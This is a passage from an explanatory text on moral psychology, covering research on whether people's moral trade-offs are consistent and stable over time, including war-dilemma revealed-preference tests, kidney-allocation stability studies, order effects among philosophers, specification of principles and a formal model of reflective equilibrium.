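Many different rightness functions could produce these answers, so Guzmán and colleagues tested whether each person's answers were consistent with any such function. Economists test shoppers' choices in the same way, using the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*. Applied to moral choices, the axiom requires that if a person's choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one solution is at least as right as another, none of her choices may directly imply that the second is more right than the first.

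Two of the actual scenarios are enough to illustrate it. In scenario A, 4 million civilians and 5 million soldiers are at risk. In scenario B, 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers are at risk. The options, in millions, are:

| | Spare all civilians | Compromises | Save all soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 4 civilians, 0 soldiers | 3 and 1; 2 and 2; 1 and 3 | 0 civilians, 5 soldiers |
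| Scenario B | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 and 3 | 0 civilians, 7 soldiers |

Suppose Ana compromises in A, sparing 1 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers, then saves all 7 million soldiers in B. Her choices pass the test because she ranked the compromise at least as high as saving 5 million soldiers in A, and ranked saving 7 million at least as high as the compromise in B. Each civilian killed saves more soldiers in B, so it makes sense that she is more willing to kill civilians there.

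Tomas does the reverse. In A he saves all 5 million soldiers rather than accept a compromise that spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers. In B he chooses the same compromise over saving 7 million soldiers. Saving 7 million soldiers is better than saving 5 million when neither option spares any civilians, so his choice in B implies that the compromise is also more right than saving 5 million. That contradicts his choice in A. No rightness function that values more lives could produce both choices.

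With 21 scenarios, every new answer can clash with earlier ones through long chains of comparisons, and a participant could commit up to 152 violations. The table shows the results for the version in which neither group was willing, alongside those of four kinds of simulated participant.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
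| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: respond to costs as the average participant did, otherwise random | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: consistent extremes, with compromises added by mistake | 39% | 62% | 3 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. People who always choose the same extreme automatically have no violations, so the second row is the important one. Consistency is hardest for people who make six or seven compromises, but 90% of those participants had seven or fewer violations, compared with 27% of simulated people who preferred extremes and compromised only by accident.

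This result rules out the idea that the compromises were noise. Guzmán and colleagues also conclude that the weighing was unconscious. The scenarios contain 29 solutions, so a participant who tried to stay consistent by deliberate reasoning might have to remember up to 435 comparisons between them. They also claim that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises.

That last claim is too strong. Suppose Tomas always goes halfway between the two extremes, and rounds in the civilians' favour when he can't go exactly halfway. He could follow this rule consciously, without remembering anything, and he would commit no violations in any of the 21 scenarios. On a straight line like this one, the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved is largest at the halfway point, so Tomas behaves as if he were maximising that product.

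The halfway rule can't explain everything participants did. Tomas would save about half the soldiers however large a sacrifice that required, and he would ignore whether anyone had consented. But 78% of participants gave different answers in their two rounds. Some may still have used the rule or a slightly more flexible version of it. A person can pass the test without an unconscious system that compares every option, so the results are much better evidence about the pattern of people's judgments than about how they reach them.

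The war dilemma is also an unusually easy case for weighing, since both values are numbers of lives. Ana can't count units of loyalty and honesty, and nobody has told her how much of one she must give up to get more of the other. It isn't clear where her third course, putting the partner off and pressing her brother to speak, would go on a graph, though it looks like a compromise. The participants answered everything in about 15 minutes, so even perfectly consistent answers don't show that they would weigh lives the same way a month later.

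### Does Greene's theory allow for compromise?

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as a refutation of Greene's dual-process theory, and specifically of an idea that Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested in 2012. The idea was that the emotional reaction against harming someone works as an alarm, an absolute demand, rather than as a currency, which a person can trade against other things. Cushman and Greene called the idea speculative and asked for a test. If the prospect of bombing civilians sets off such an alarm, every compromise in the war dilemma should feel wrong, because every compromise kills some civilians.

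Greene (2023) replied in a letter that his theory leaves room for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that he missed their main point, which was that people's compromises were consistent. They accept that a dual-process mind could respond to losses, as Greene says, but the simulated participants had shown that this isn't enough to make a person's answers consistent. Greene had cited an earlier paper of his as presenting a version of the theory in which the two processes combine. Cosmides and her colleagues object that people in that study judged only extreme options, and that the paper doesn't describe how anyone would settle on a particular number of civilians.

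The results are strong evidence against the claim that an aversion to killing is never negotiable, at least when the killing is a bombing campaign by a foreign country. A defender of Greene could say that deciding a war policy on a screen never sets off the alarm that pushing a man does. This is a reasonable worry, but Guzmán and colleagues point out that the bombing of civilians in the Second World War caused enough outrage to change the laws of war. Greene is right, though, that compromises alone don't refute the idea of two processes.

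The reply's title says that *no* version of the theory can explain the results, which seems wrong. Suppose that one process penalises each option according to how many civilians it kills, another credits it for the soldiers it saves, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If she gives each additional soldier a little less weight, she will often compromise, and her answers will be consistent as long as her penalties and credits stay the same. This would be both a dual-process theory and a trade-off system. Greene hasn't spelled out such a version, so he can't claim to have predicted the results. But the war dilemma experiment measured only what people chose, so it can't distinguish this version from the system Guzmán's group proposes. Greene has also moved away from his original theory. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that sacrificial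 dilemmas don't pit a fast process against a slow one, but maintains, mainly because of evidence from patients with brain damage, that two distinct processes are at work.

### Separate appraisals in the brain

The earlier paper that Greene cited is Shenhav and Greene (2014), *Integrative moral judgment*. Shenhav and Greene scanned 35 people who read 48 dilemmas like the trolley cases. After each dilemma, participants answered one of three questions about the two options: which would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. Participants didn't know which question they would get until they had read the whole dilemma.

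Shenhav and Greene then tried to predict each person's answers about acceptability from everyone else's average answers to the other two questions. Both averages helped. On the same four-point scale, a one-point rise in how good the results seemed went with a rise of 0.60 in how acceptable the harmful option was judged to be, and a one-point rise in how bad it felt went with a fall of 0.30. So people's overall judgments depended on both results and feelings. Nearly everybody thought that the harmful option had better results, so the answers to that question varied little, and the larger number doesn't mean that results matter twice as much as feelings.

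The amygdala was more active when people felt worse about the harmful option and when they judged it less acceptable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when people made an overall judgment than when they considered only the outcomes or only their feelings. Shenhav and Greene concluded that the amygdala supplies an emotional reaction and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines it with an assessment of the outcomes.

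If this second area merely combines the two sides, damage to it should make people's judgments worse in general, but patients with such damage approve of harmful acts more often. Shenhav and Greene suggest that the emotional reaction can influence a considered judgment only through this area, whereas explicit reasoning about outcomes can influence it by another route. Damage would then block the influence of the emotional reaction but not that of the reasoning. They proposed this explanation after the fact and said that it needed further testing.

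The researchers acknowledge that they asked each participant only one question about each dilemma, so they couldn't follow how one person's two appraisals merged into a judgment. The same scans allow other interpretations, and Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, proposed that the area regulates emotion.

Later brain imaging research came closer to separating how people feel about an action from how much good they think it would do. Participants first appraised individual actions in both ways, then made difficult judgments about combinations of those actions. The results fit a model in which separate brain systems make the two appraisals independently and at the same time, then pass them on to be combined into an overall value. People seem to combine considerations in much the same way when choosing between ordinary purchases.

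If this is right, feelings and outcomes are inputs to one judgment, and it is misleading to picture reason struggling to override emotion. A rightness function would require roughly this kind of combination. But scans can't show that people combine the inputs by the same function in every scenario, and neither study tested whether people's judgments were consistent in that way.

### Rules, outcomes and imagined agreement

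None of this explains why people weigh these particular inputs, such as a rule against killing and a count of survivors. Levine, Chater and colleagues argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* that both are shortcuts to the same goal. On their view, morality exists to help people with different interests reach arrangements that benefit everyone involved. Ideally, those people would negotiate together. They rarely have the time, information or patience, so they use easier methods that usually give a similar answer.

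The ideal has a precise form in simple cases. In the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, two people choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Suppose they have ten tokens to share, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The largest total comes from giving all ten to the second, who gets $20, but the first would never agree to that. The products for some possible divisions are:

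- 4 tokens to the first and 6 to the second: $4 × $12 = 48
- 5 each: $5 × $10 = 50
- 6 to the first and 4 to the second: $6 × $8 = 48

So they should take five each, although the total is then only $15. In laboratory experiments, people dividing things tend to settle close to the Nash solution and consider the result fair. Tomas's halfway rule uses the same calculation. By splitting the difference, he gives the civilians and soldiers what they would agree on if they bargained as equals and would gain nothing if the talks failed.

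Levine and colleagues describe two ways of saving effort. People can reuse an agreement by following a general rule instead of negotiating each case afresh, or they can imagine a negotiation instead of holding one. A rule such as "keep your promises" takes almost no effort to apply but will sometimes fit the case badly. Working out how each option would affect everybody takes more effort, imagining what the people concerned would agree to can take more still, and actually talking to them often takes the most.

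Ana could use any of these. If she followed the rule about promises, she would stay silent. If the matter seems serious enough to need more thought, she might consider how much not knowing will harm the partner. Or she could imagine her brother and his partner discussing, in general terms, what a sister should do in this position. They might well agree that she should keep the secret for a few days and press her brother to tell. She can hardly ask them to have this discussion, because asking would give the secret away.

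This account explains why people sometimes set a rule aside, which theories of fixed rules struggle to do. It also differs from Ross's view of moral conflict, in which loyalty and the duty to help are distinct and either may have to give way. If Levine and her co-authors are right, Ana may be torn because two approximations to the same ideal conflict, and more thought could in principle show her which is closer.

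The theory needs a measure of how much effort thinking takes that is independent of what people do. Otherwise it could fit any choice, because one can always say that further thought wasn't worth the effort when someone follows a rule and was worth it when she departs from it. It can also be unclear what people would agree to. If the six people in the footbridge case bargained on the day, the man on the bridge would refuse to be pushed. If they bargained before knowing where each would stand, they would have reason to agree to pushing, since it would give each of them a five-in-six chance of surviving instead of one in six. Most people judge that pushing is wrong, which matches only the first bargain.

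Bargaining also favours the strong, because somebody who will go hungry if the talks fail has to accept a worse deal than somebody who will hardly notice. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights, and they don't claim their theory covers all of morality.

### Trades people refuse

In all these theories, people are willing to trade one value for another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied cases in which they are unwilling. He calls a choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, a *tragic trade-off*. A choice between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a life and a sum of money, is a *taboo trade-off*.

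In a well-known experiment, Tetlock and his collaborators asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could pay for a young boy's expensive liver transplant or spend the money on other things the hospital needed. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The taboo choice outraged participants more. They thought better of him for agonising over which boy to save, but worse of him for taking his time to choose between the boy and the money, even if he saved the boy in the end.

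Perhaps these participants gave the boy's life so much weight that no amount of money could outweigh it. Similarly, someone in the war dilemma might spare as many civilians as possible and consider soldiers only to break ties. Her answers would be consistent, but no smooth rightness function could represent her ranking, because no number of soldiers would make up for one civilian. Her choices in the experiment would match those of someone who counts a civilian as eight soldiers, because one civilian's death never saved more than about seven soldiers.

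It is hard to believe, though, that people give life infinite weight over money. Parents who would be appalled at putting a price on their daughter's life will drive her across town for a cheaper pair of shoes, which slightly increases her risk of dying. If they gave her life absolute priority over money, they would stay at home. People seem to make such trades all the time when nobody describes them as trades.

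The participants' reaction to the slow administrator suggests a better explanation. Since he made the choice they wanted, they must have objected to his treating the question as open, not to the weights that determined his choice. Similarly, a friend who has to think about whether to betray you has let you down even if he decides not to. So refusing to weigh can be part of what loyalty or respect for life requires, as well as a sign of how much a person values them. It may also express a belief that life and money can't be measured on a common scale, but people who believe this can still choose the boy without hesitation.

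A theory of weighing can account for this by adding an earlier step, in which the mind decides which considerations and options to compare. The system that Guzmán's group describes already includes such a step, because the mind first works out which solutions are available, and it might never include a shameful one. But if a person never considered an option, her failure to choose it is no evidence of the weights she would have used. If the partner offered Ana £500 to reveal what her brother had told her, she would be insulted, but that wouldn't show that she values loyalty at more than £500. Tomas could give the same weights to loyalty, honesty and care as Ana does and still differ from her, if he saw nothing wrong with asking how much the partner was willing to pay.

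## How steady one person's moral judgments are

The participants in the war dilemma gave consistent answers over about 15 minutes. Suppose a researcher gives Ana a story about another woman in the same situation as hers, and Ana says the woman should keep the secret. A week later, Ana reads the same story and says the woman should tell. If people often change their answers like this, it is doubtful that Ana has fixed weights for loyalty and honesty.

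Her answer could have changed because of random error, for instance if she misread the question or guessed. Something irrelevant could have swayed her, such as the wording or the story she had read just before. Or she could have changed her mind after thinking of something she had overlooked.

Asking twice can't separate these causes. To find out whether wording or order affects answers, researchers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Random errors roughly cancel out in large groups, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the wording or order. To tell errors from changes of mind, researchers can ask a third time. Someone who has changed her mind should repeat her new answer, while someone whose second answer was a slip will usually go back to her first.

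*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a forum survey of this research, points out that deciding an influence is irrelevant also requires a moral judgment. Hardly any moral theory treats the order in which someone reads two stories as relevant. Whether it matters that a killer touches his victim is more debatable.

### Asking again after a week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, and asked them again six to eight days later. Participants rated whether the character should sacrifice one person to save others, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). The researchers changed the characters' names so that fewer people would recognise the stories. After another week, 241 participants answered a third time. The table shows how many *reversed*, meaning they moved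 from one side of the midpoint to the other.

| Dilemma | Reversed between first and second answers (95% interval) | Reversed between second and third |
|---|---|---|
| Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 20% (16–26) | 16% |
| Divert a shark towards one swimmer | 16% (12–21) | 17% |
| Kill one hostage so that the others go free | 16% (12–21) | 15% |
| Smother a crying baby to save those in hiding | 12% (9–16) | 10% |
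| Push a man off the footbridge | 10% (7–14) | 7% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 8% (5–11) | 6% |

On average, 14% of judgments reversed in the first week, and those that reversed moved by 3.6 points, about half the scale. But 46% of participants reversed on none of the six dilemmas, and another 33% on only one.

Even a fairly low error rate could produce these figures. Suppose each person has a settled answer and gives the opposite one by mistake with probability *e*. A person's two answers differ when exactly one is a mistake, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This equals 0.14 when *e* is 0.076, so people could give their settled answer more than 92% of the time and still reverse this often.

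The third round tests that explanation. Participants who reversed in the first week were more likely than others to reverse in the second (odds ratio 4.94). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes generally did not last, and so were mostly not changes of mind for a reason. That seems a little too strong. About 12% of all participants reversed in the second week, so the odds ratio implies that roughly a third of the earlier reversers reversed again, compared with about 9% of the others. If every reversal were a random error, half of the earlier reversers should have reversed again, because the error is as likely to be in the first answer as in the second. The estimate is rough and ignores people who moved to the midpoint, but it suggests that some changes did last.

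Few of the reversals seem to have come from reasoning, though. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and those people accounted for 19% of the reversals in the first week. People are often wrong about why they did something, so this is weak evidence on its own. But people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their judgments, which also counts against reasoning as the main cause.

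Erik Helzer and his collaborators were more optimistic about people's consistency in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). In their first study, 122 adults answered yes or no to five dilemmas in each of two sessions, at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found a correlation of 0.66 and say that they replicated the result. However, they calculated a correlation for each dilemma and averaged those, whereas Helzer's group averaged each person's answers before correlating them. Averaging answers removes some of the random error, so the two figures measure different things.

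Both figures are correlations, so they measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another, not how often people change their minds. If everyone became one point more disapproving, the correlation would be 1, although every person had changed. So Helzer's group can be right that some people are consistently more willing than others to approve of sacrifices, even if a person's answer to one dilemma is a poor guide to what they will say next week.

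Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. In two studies of a questionnaire about general moral statements, the correlations between repeated answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. The table also does not clearly show more reversals for harder dilemmas. Participants reversed least often about the organ case, on which people largely agree, but they reversed less often about the crying baby, Greene's example of a difficult dilemma, than about the gas case.

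### Choosing who gets a kidney

Repeated choices between two patients give a better test of whether people are less steady in hard cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time spent waiting, the amount they could work afterwards, and their level of obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

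The researchers analysed the answers of 52 people. They defined a person's stability on a pair of patients as the share of times she made her more common choice, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial pairs. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six. In the smaller study, which analysed 19 people, average stability was 90% on the one pair that turned out to be controversial.

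With a stability of 86%, answers can reverse more than 14% of the time. Someone who chooses one patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. The average across participants is lower, between 17% and 20%, because some never wavered and others were close to guessing.

An easy pair could contain as many differences as a controversial one, so the amount to compare wasn't the whole explanation. In one easy pair, the patients differed in all five respects, but one had every advantage except that he would work ten fewer hours a week. In one controversial pair, which also differed in all five, one patient would gain five more years of life, had one more dependent and was a healthier weight, while the other had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week.

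To measure how close each choice was, Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each participant gave to each detail, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. In their model, the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the patient with the higher score. Suppose Ana gives 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.3 to each year of waiting:

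- One patient would gain 10 more years, but the other has waited 2 years longer. The difference is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and Ana chooses the first patient about 60% of the time.
- One patient would gain 25 more years and has also waited 5 years longer. The difference is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and Ana chooses that patient about 98% of the time.

The same weights can therefore produce a nearly random answer in one case and a very reliable one in another. As the model predicts, participants' choices on the controversial pairs were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This result is somewhat circular, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated choices whose stability they wanted to explain. But *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weights from other pairs and found the same pattern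 in 404 people over three to five sessions. Those participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

So reversals do cluster in close calls. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since in one controversial pair Boerstler's participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds).

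Random error is not the whole explanation either. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. The trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12), but random error would be the same after two days as after ten, so some people probably changed how much weight they gave to different details. Many of the steadier participants also came to rely more on whichever detail mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out a policy, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from the choices alone.

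In interviews about similar cases, four people changed their minds as they reasoned aloud about whether some detail of a patient mattered (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why dependents were or were not important. These two changed their minds for a reason, but the change also suggests that they had not settled how much dependents count before they were asked.

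### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Professional philosophers' moral judgments also shift with the order in which they consider cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of cases in different orders. People who judged the footbridge case before the switch case were more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad than people who judged the switch case first. Order affected judgments of the switch more than judgments of the footbridge. This may be because people who have just condemned pushing one man to save five find it hard to approve of killing one man with a lever.

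The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It even influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments no less than the others'. The waiting period made no difference, and neither did expertise on these dilemmas or already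 having what the philosophers said was a stable opinion.

The study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and will otherwise save nobody. Another version describes the same outcome of programme A as 600 deaths. Both programmes save 200 people on average, but people tend to prefer the certain option when the text describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths, and the philosophers in the study showed the same pattern.

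Fifteen seconds is a short time to reconsider a moral problem, so the experiment doesn't show that long reflection is useless. But many of the philosophers must have thought about trolley cases for far longer before they took part. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

Comparisons between groups can't show how many people would judge differently if the order changed. If 60% approve of an act in one order and 50% in the other, the order might change the verdict of one person in ten, or it might move 40% of people one way and 30% the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this objection to earlier research on wording and argue for testing the same people with both versions. Order effects are good evidence that irrelevant things influence verdicts, but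 until more researchers test people this way, they are poor evidence of how unsteady a typical person is.

### One counterexample against a principle

People sometimes change their minds because a case gives them a reason to. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel showed this in 2015 with participants who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving the most lives. The participants read a dilemma in which following the principle would require an act that nearly everybody rejects. They rejected the act too, and afterwards they were less confident in the principle. They were still less confident several hours later.

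Philosophers hope for this kind of change, in which a person notices that two of her views conflict and revises one. But the participants' values may not have changed. They may have agreed with the principle at first because it sounded reasonable and they hadn't thought of an exception. If so, they learned from the dilemma that they had never accepted it without limits.

Holyoak and Powell (2016) propose a more general theory in which moral judgment is a search for coherence. Principles, beliefs about the facts, feelings and verdicts support or conflict with one another, and the mind adjusts them together until they fit reasonably well. A principle can change a verdict, as in ordinary reasoning, but a verdict can also change a principle or a belief.

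Part of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Holyoak and Dan Simon about a libel case. A company was suing a shareholder who had criticised it on an electronic message board. Before reading about the case, participants rated how much they agreed with arguments relevant to it, such as those about whether a message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. After reaching a verdict, they rated the arguments again and agreed more with those that favoured the side they had chosen, even when those arguments were logically unrelated to each other.

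This theory predicts that if Ana decides to stay silent, her promise will come to seem more solemn and the partner's distress less urgent. Haidt would say that she found these reasons after reaching her verdict. Holyoak and Powell think instead that the adjustment begins while people are still deciding, and that the reasons also help determine the verdict. The theory could also explain the order effects, because once someone has judged the footbridge case, her answer to the switch case has to fit that judgment as well as her other views.

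It also makes weights harder to measure. If a researcher asks Ana only after her decision how much loyalty and honesty matter to her, her answers may exaggerate a difference that was tiny when she began. Asking her before, during and after the decision would be better.

### Settled values or values made up on the spot

Perhaps Ana's values have settled weights, and her answers vary because she applies those weights imperfectly. Or perhaps she partly constructs her values when she has to choose. In that case, she knows in advance that promises and honesty both matter, but she works out how much each counts tonight from whatever is on her mind.

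Both accounts predict that people will reverse mostly in close calls, where a small error or a small change of emphasis can change the answer. That pattern is the clearest result of the kidney studies, so the result doesn't favour either account. The accounts differ about what would happen if a researcher asked Ana the same question many times in each of two forms. If her weights are settled and her answers vary only through random error, the errors will cancel out and she will favour the same option in both forms. If she constructs her weights, the form of the question may affect them, and she may reliably favour silence in one form and telling in the other.

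Landy, Lemli and colleagues found something close to the second pattern in *Moral preference reversals*. In six studies with 719 participants, people's judgments about which of two acts in a sacrificial dilemma was more moral could depend on how the researchers asked for the judgment. The order and wording effects also fit this pattern. Someone who believes in settled weights could call these influences biases that push people away from what they really value, but would then have to say which form of the question reveals the true weights. In the disease scenario, it is hard to see why describing the outcomes as lives saved would be more or less accurate than describing them as deaths.

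An extreme version of the constructed account, in which people invent their values afresh in each session, is much less plausible. Boerstler's participants chose the same patient 99% of the time when the choice was easy, which would be very unlikely if that version were true. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, also note that people tend to keep attitudes they regard as moral when someone directly challenges them.

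The evidence fits best with something in between. As with the ranges that allow for parity, Ana's values might require loyalty to count for between 4 and 6 without fixing an exact value. That range would settle easy cases, but the order of the questions or a remark from Tomas could decide close ones. Practice might narrow the range. Participants in the three-round study did become a little steadier, with the correlation rising from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two. But they may just have remembered their answers, and some of the less careful participants had dropped out.

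### Comparing two people who waver

Because one person's judgments vary, it is harder to tell whether two people share a morality. Suppose Ana and Tomas each judge one of the controversial kidney pairs, and each chooses their usual patient 86% of the time. If they usually prefer the same patient, they will agree on a single occasion with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, and will appear to disagree nearly a quarter of the time. If they usually prefer different patients, they will still agree about 24% of the time.

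If the wavering is random, asking repeatedly solves most of the problem. Someone who chooses her usual patient 86% of the time will choose that patient in at least three of five attempts about 98% of the time. Comparing Ana's majority answer with Tomas's would give the right result about 96% of the time. But if Ana and Tomas partly construct their values as they answer, asking the same way five times might only measure more precisely the answers that one order and wording produce. The researcher would also need to vary the order and wording, and might find that Ana and Tomas agree in some versions and not in others.

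People's agreement with themselves is also the right standard for judging their agreement with others. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice between every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. On the face of it, people disagreed with others only slightly more than with themselves.

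The real difference is probably larger. The researchers compared each person with herself using two single sessions, but they compared different people using models trained on all their sessions, and those models contain less random error. Even for a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs. Still, much of what looks like moral disagreement in a one-off survey may be people wavering over close calls. If Ana says "tell" and Tomas says "stay silent", a researcher should ask them again a week later before concluding that they weigh loyalty and honesty differently.

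## Settling a conflict by reflection

If the order of a few questions can move Ana from silence to telling, she might reasonably want a method for making up her mind. Ross offered none, since he thought people have to judge each case without a ranking of duties. Other philosophers have suggested methods she could use, such as making her principles more specific, adjusting her principles and verdicts until they fit together, or treating her values as voters and counting the votes. Any of these might reveal an answer already implicit in her values, or create a new one. If reflection creates answers, two people with the same values could reflect carefully and still disagree.

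### Narrowing a principle

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people can settle many conflicts by *specification*, which means adding detail to a principle about when, how or to whom it applies. Once the principle is narrow enough, it no longer clashes with the other one. Ana could narrow either of hers:

- Keep promises of secrecy, unless the person who asks shares a home with the person the secret is about.
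- Answer questions truthfully, unless the truth is somebody else's secret.

She can narrow the principle about promises and tell the partner, or narrow the principle about honesty and stay silent. Either way, the conflict disappears and she doesn't have to abandon a principle over a hard case. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) describes Richardson's proposal as a highly acclaimed method of making ethical theories stable.

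One objection is that the narrowing can be arbitrary. If Ana can add whatever clause produces the answer she is leaning towards, she is still weighing loyalty against honesty and then stating the result as a rule.

Some clauses are better than others, though. A clause should fit the reason for keeping the promise. The exception in "Keep your promises except on Thursdays" has nothing to do with why promises matter. The man who promised to replace his friend's violin string can add "if he is still able to play", because the point of the promise was to let his friend play. Ana's first clause, an exception for people who live with her brother, defeats the purpose of her promise, since he wanted secrecy because he dreads becoming a patient in his own home. Her second clause does better, but she has to accept it in other cases too. Suppose her own husband were ill and his sister lied to her about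 it. If Ana would feel wronged, she doesn't really accept the clause.

Tests like these exclude bad clauses, but they may leave several that conflict. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, argues that resolving conflicts between principles always requires judgment, in ethics and in law, and that such a judgment isn't arbitrary as long as it stays within what the principles require. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a mechanical procedure, but Ana and Tomas could both stay within the same two principles, each narrow a different one, and reach opposite verdicts.

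Specification also has trouble explaining moral residue. Ross holds that a promise still counts even when something weightier overrides it, which explains why Ana would owe her brother an apology for telling. If her narrowed principle never covered tonight's question, she has broken no rule and has nothing to apologise for. A defender could say that the original principle still applies alongside the narrower one, but then the conflict remains.

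In the violin case, the narrowing seems to reveal something both friends already understood. Ana can check whether her own narrowing does too by comparing it with what she thought about other people's secrets before tonight. If the clause matches those earlier judgments, she probably already accepted the principle, but if it fits only tonight's case, she has probably made it up.

### Fitting principles and verdicts together

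*Reflective equilibrium* turns this kind of checking into a general method. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference, and Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. A person starts with her moral views, looks for principles that would make sense of them, and revises either the views or the principles until the two fit.

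This leaves a lot unclear, including how she should choose between two principles that each fit some of her views. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) therefore sets out a formal model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the logical relations between them. The person's *commitments are* the sentences she accepts. She needn't have a view on everything, and she can't accept both a sentence and its direct negation, but her commitments may contain a hidden contradiction. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles.

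The model scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

- *Account* measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person doesn't accept.
- *Systematicity* is higher when the theory has few principles and many consequences.
- *Faithfulness* falls when the person denies or drops one of her original commitments. She can add new ones at no cost.

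The total is a weighted sum. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues used

total = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person first picks the theory with the highest total, given her current commitments. She then picks the commitments with the highest total, given that theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The total never falls and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always stops.

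Beisbart and colleagues illustrated this with seven abstract sentences, two of which imply or contradict various others. Ana's case can supply concrete sentences in their place. Suppose the *privacy rule* is that private facts about a person belong to him, so that he is entitled to know them and only he may pass them on. The *openness rule* is that anyone who knows something that will change another person's life should tell that person. The rules bear on five verdicts as follows.

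| Verdict | Privacy rule | Openness rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to gossip about a neighbour's debts | implies it | no bearing |
| Ana should keep the illness from the partner | implies it | contradicts it |
| A doctor should tell a patient his own diagnosis | implies it | implies it |
| A friend should tell a woman that her fiancé is hiding large debts | contradicts it | implies it |
| A seller should tell a buyer that the house floods | no bearing | implies it |

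Suppose that Ana begins by accepting all five verdicts. The process then goes like this:

1. The best theory is the openness rule plus the verdict about gossip, which serves as a second principle. The privacy rule plus the verdict about the seller would score equally well, so the program chooses between them at random.
2. Ana brings her commitments into line with this theory. She accepts the openness rule, rejects the privacy rule and decides that she should tell the partner after all.
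3. She drops the verdict about gossip from her theory, because a theory with one principle is more systematic. Suppose this lowers account from 1 to 0.98 and raises systematicity from 0.98 to 1. Leaving out faithfulness, which doesn't change at this step, her total rises from 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.889 to 0.35 × 0.98 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.893.
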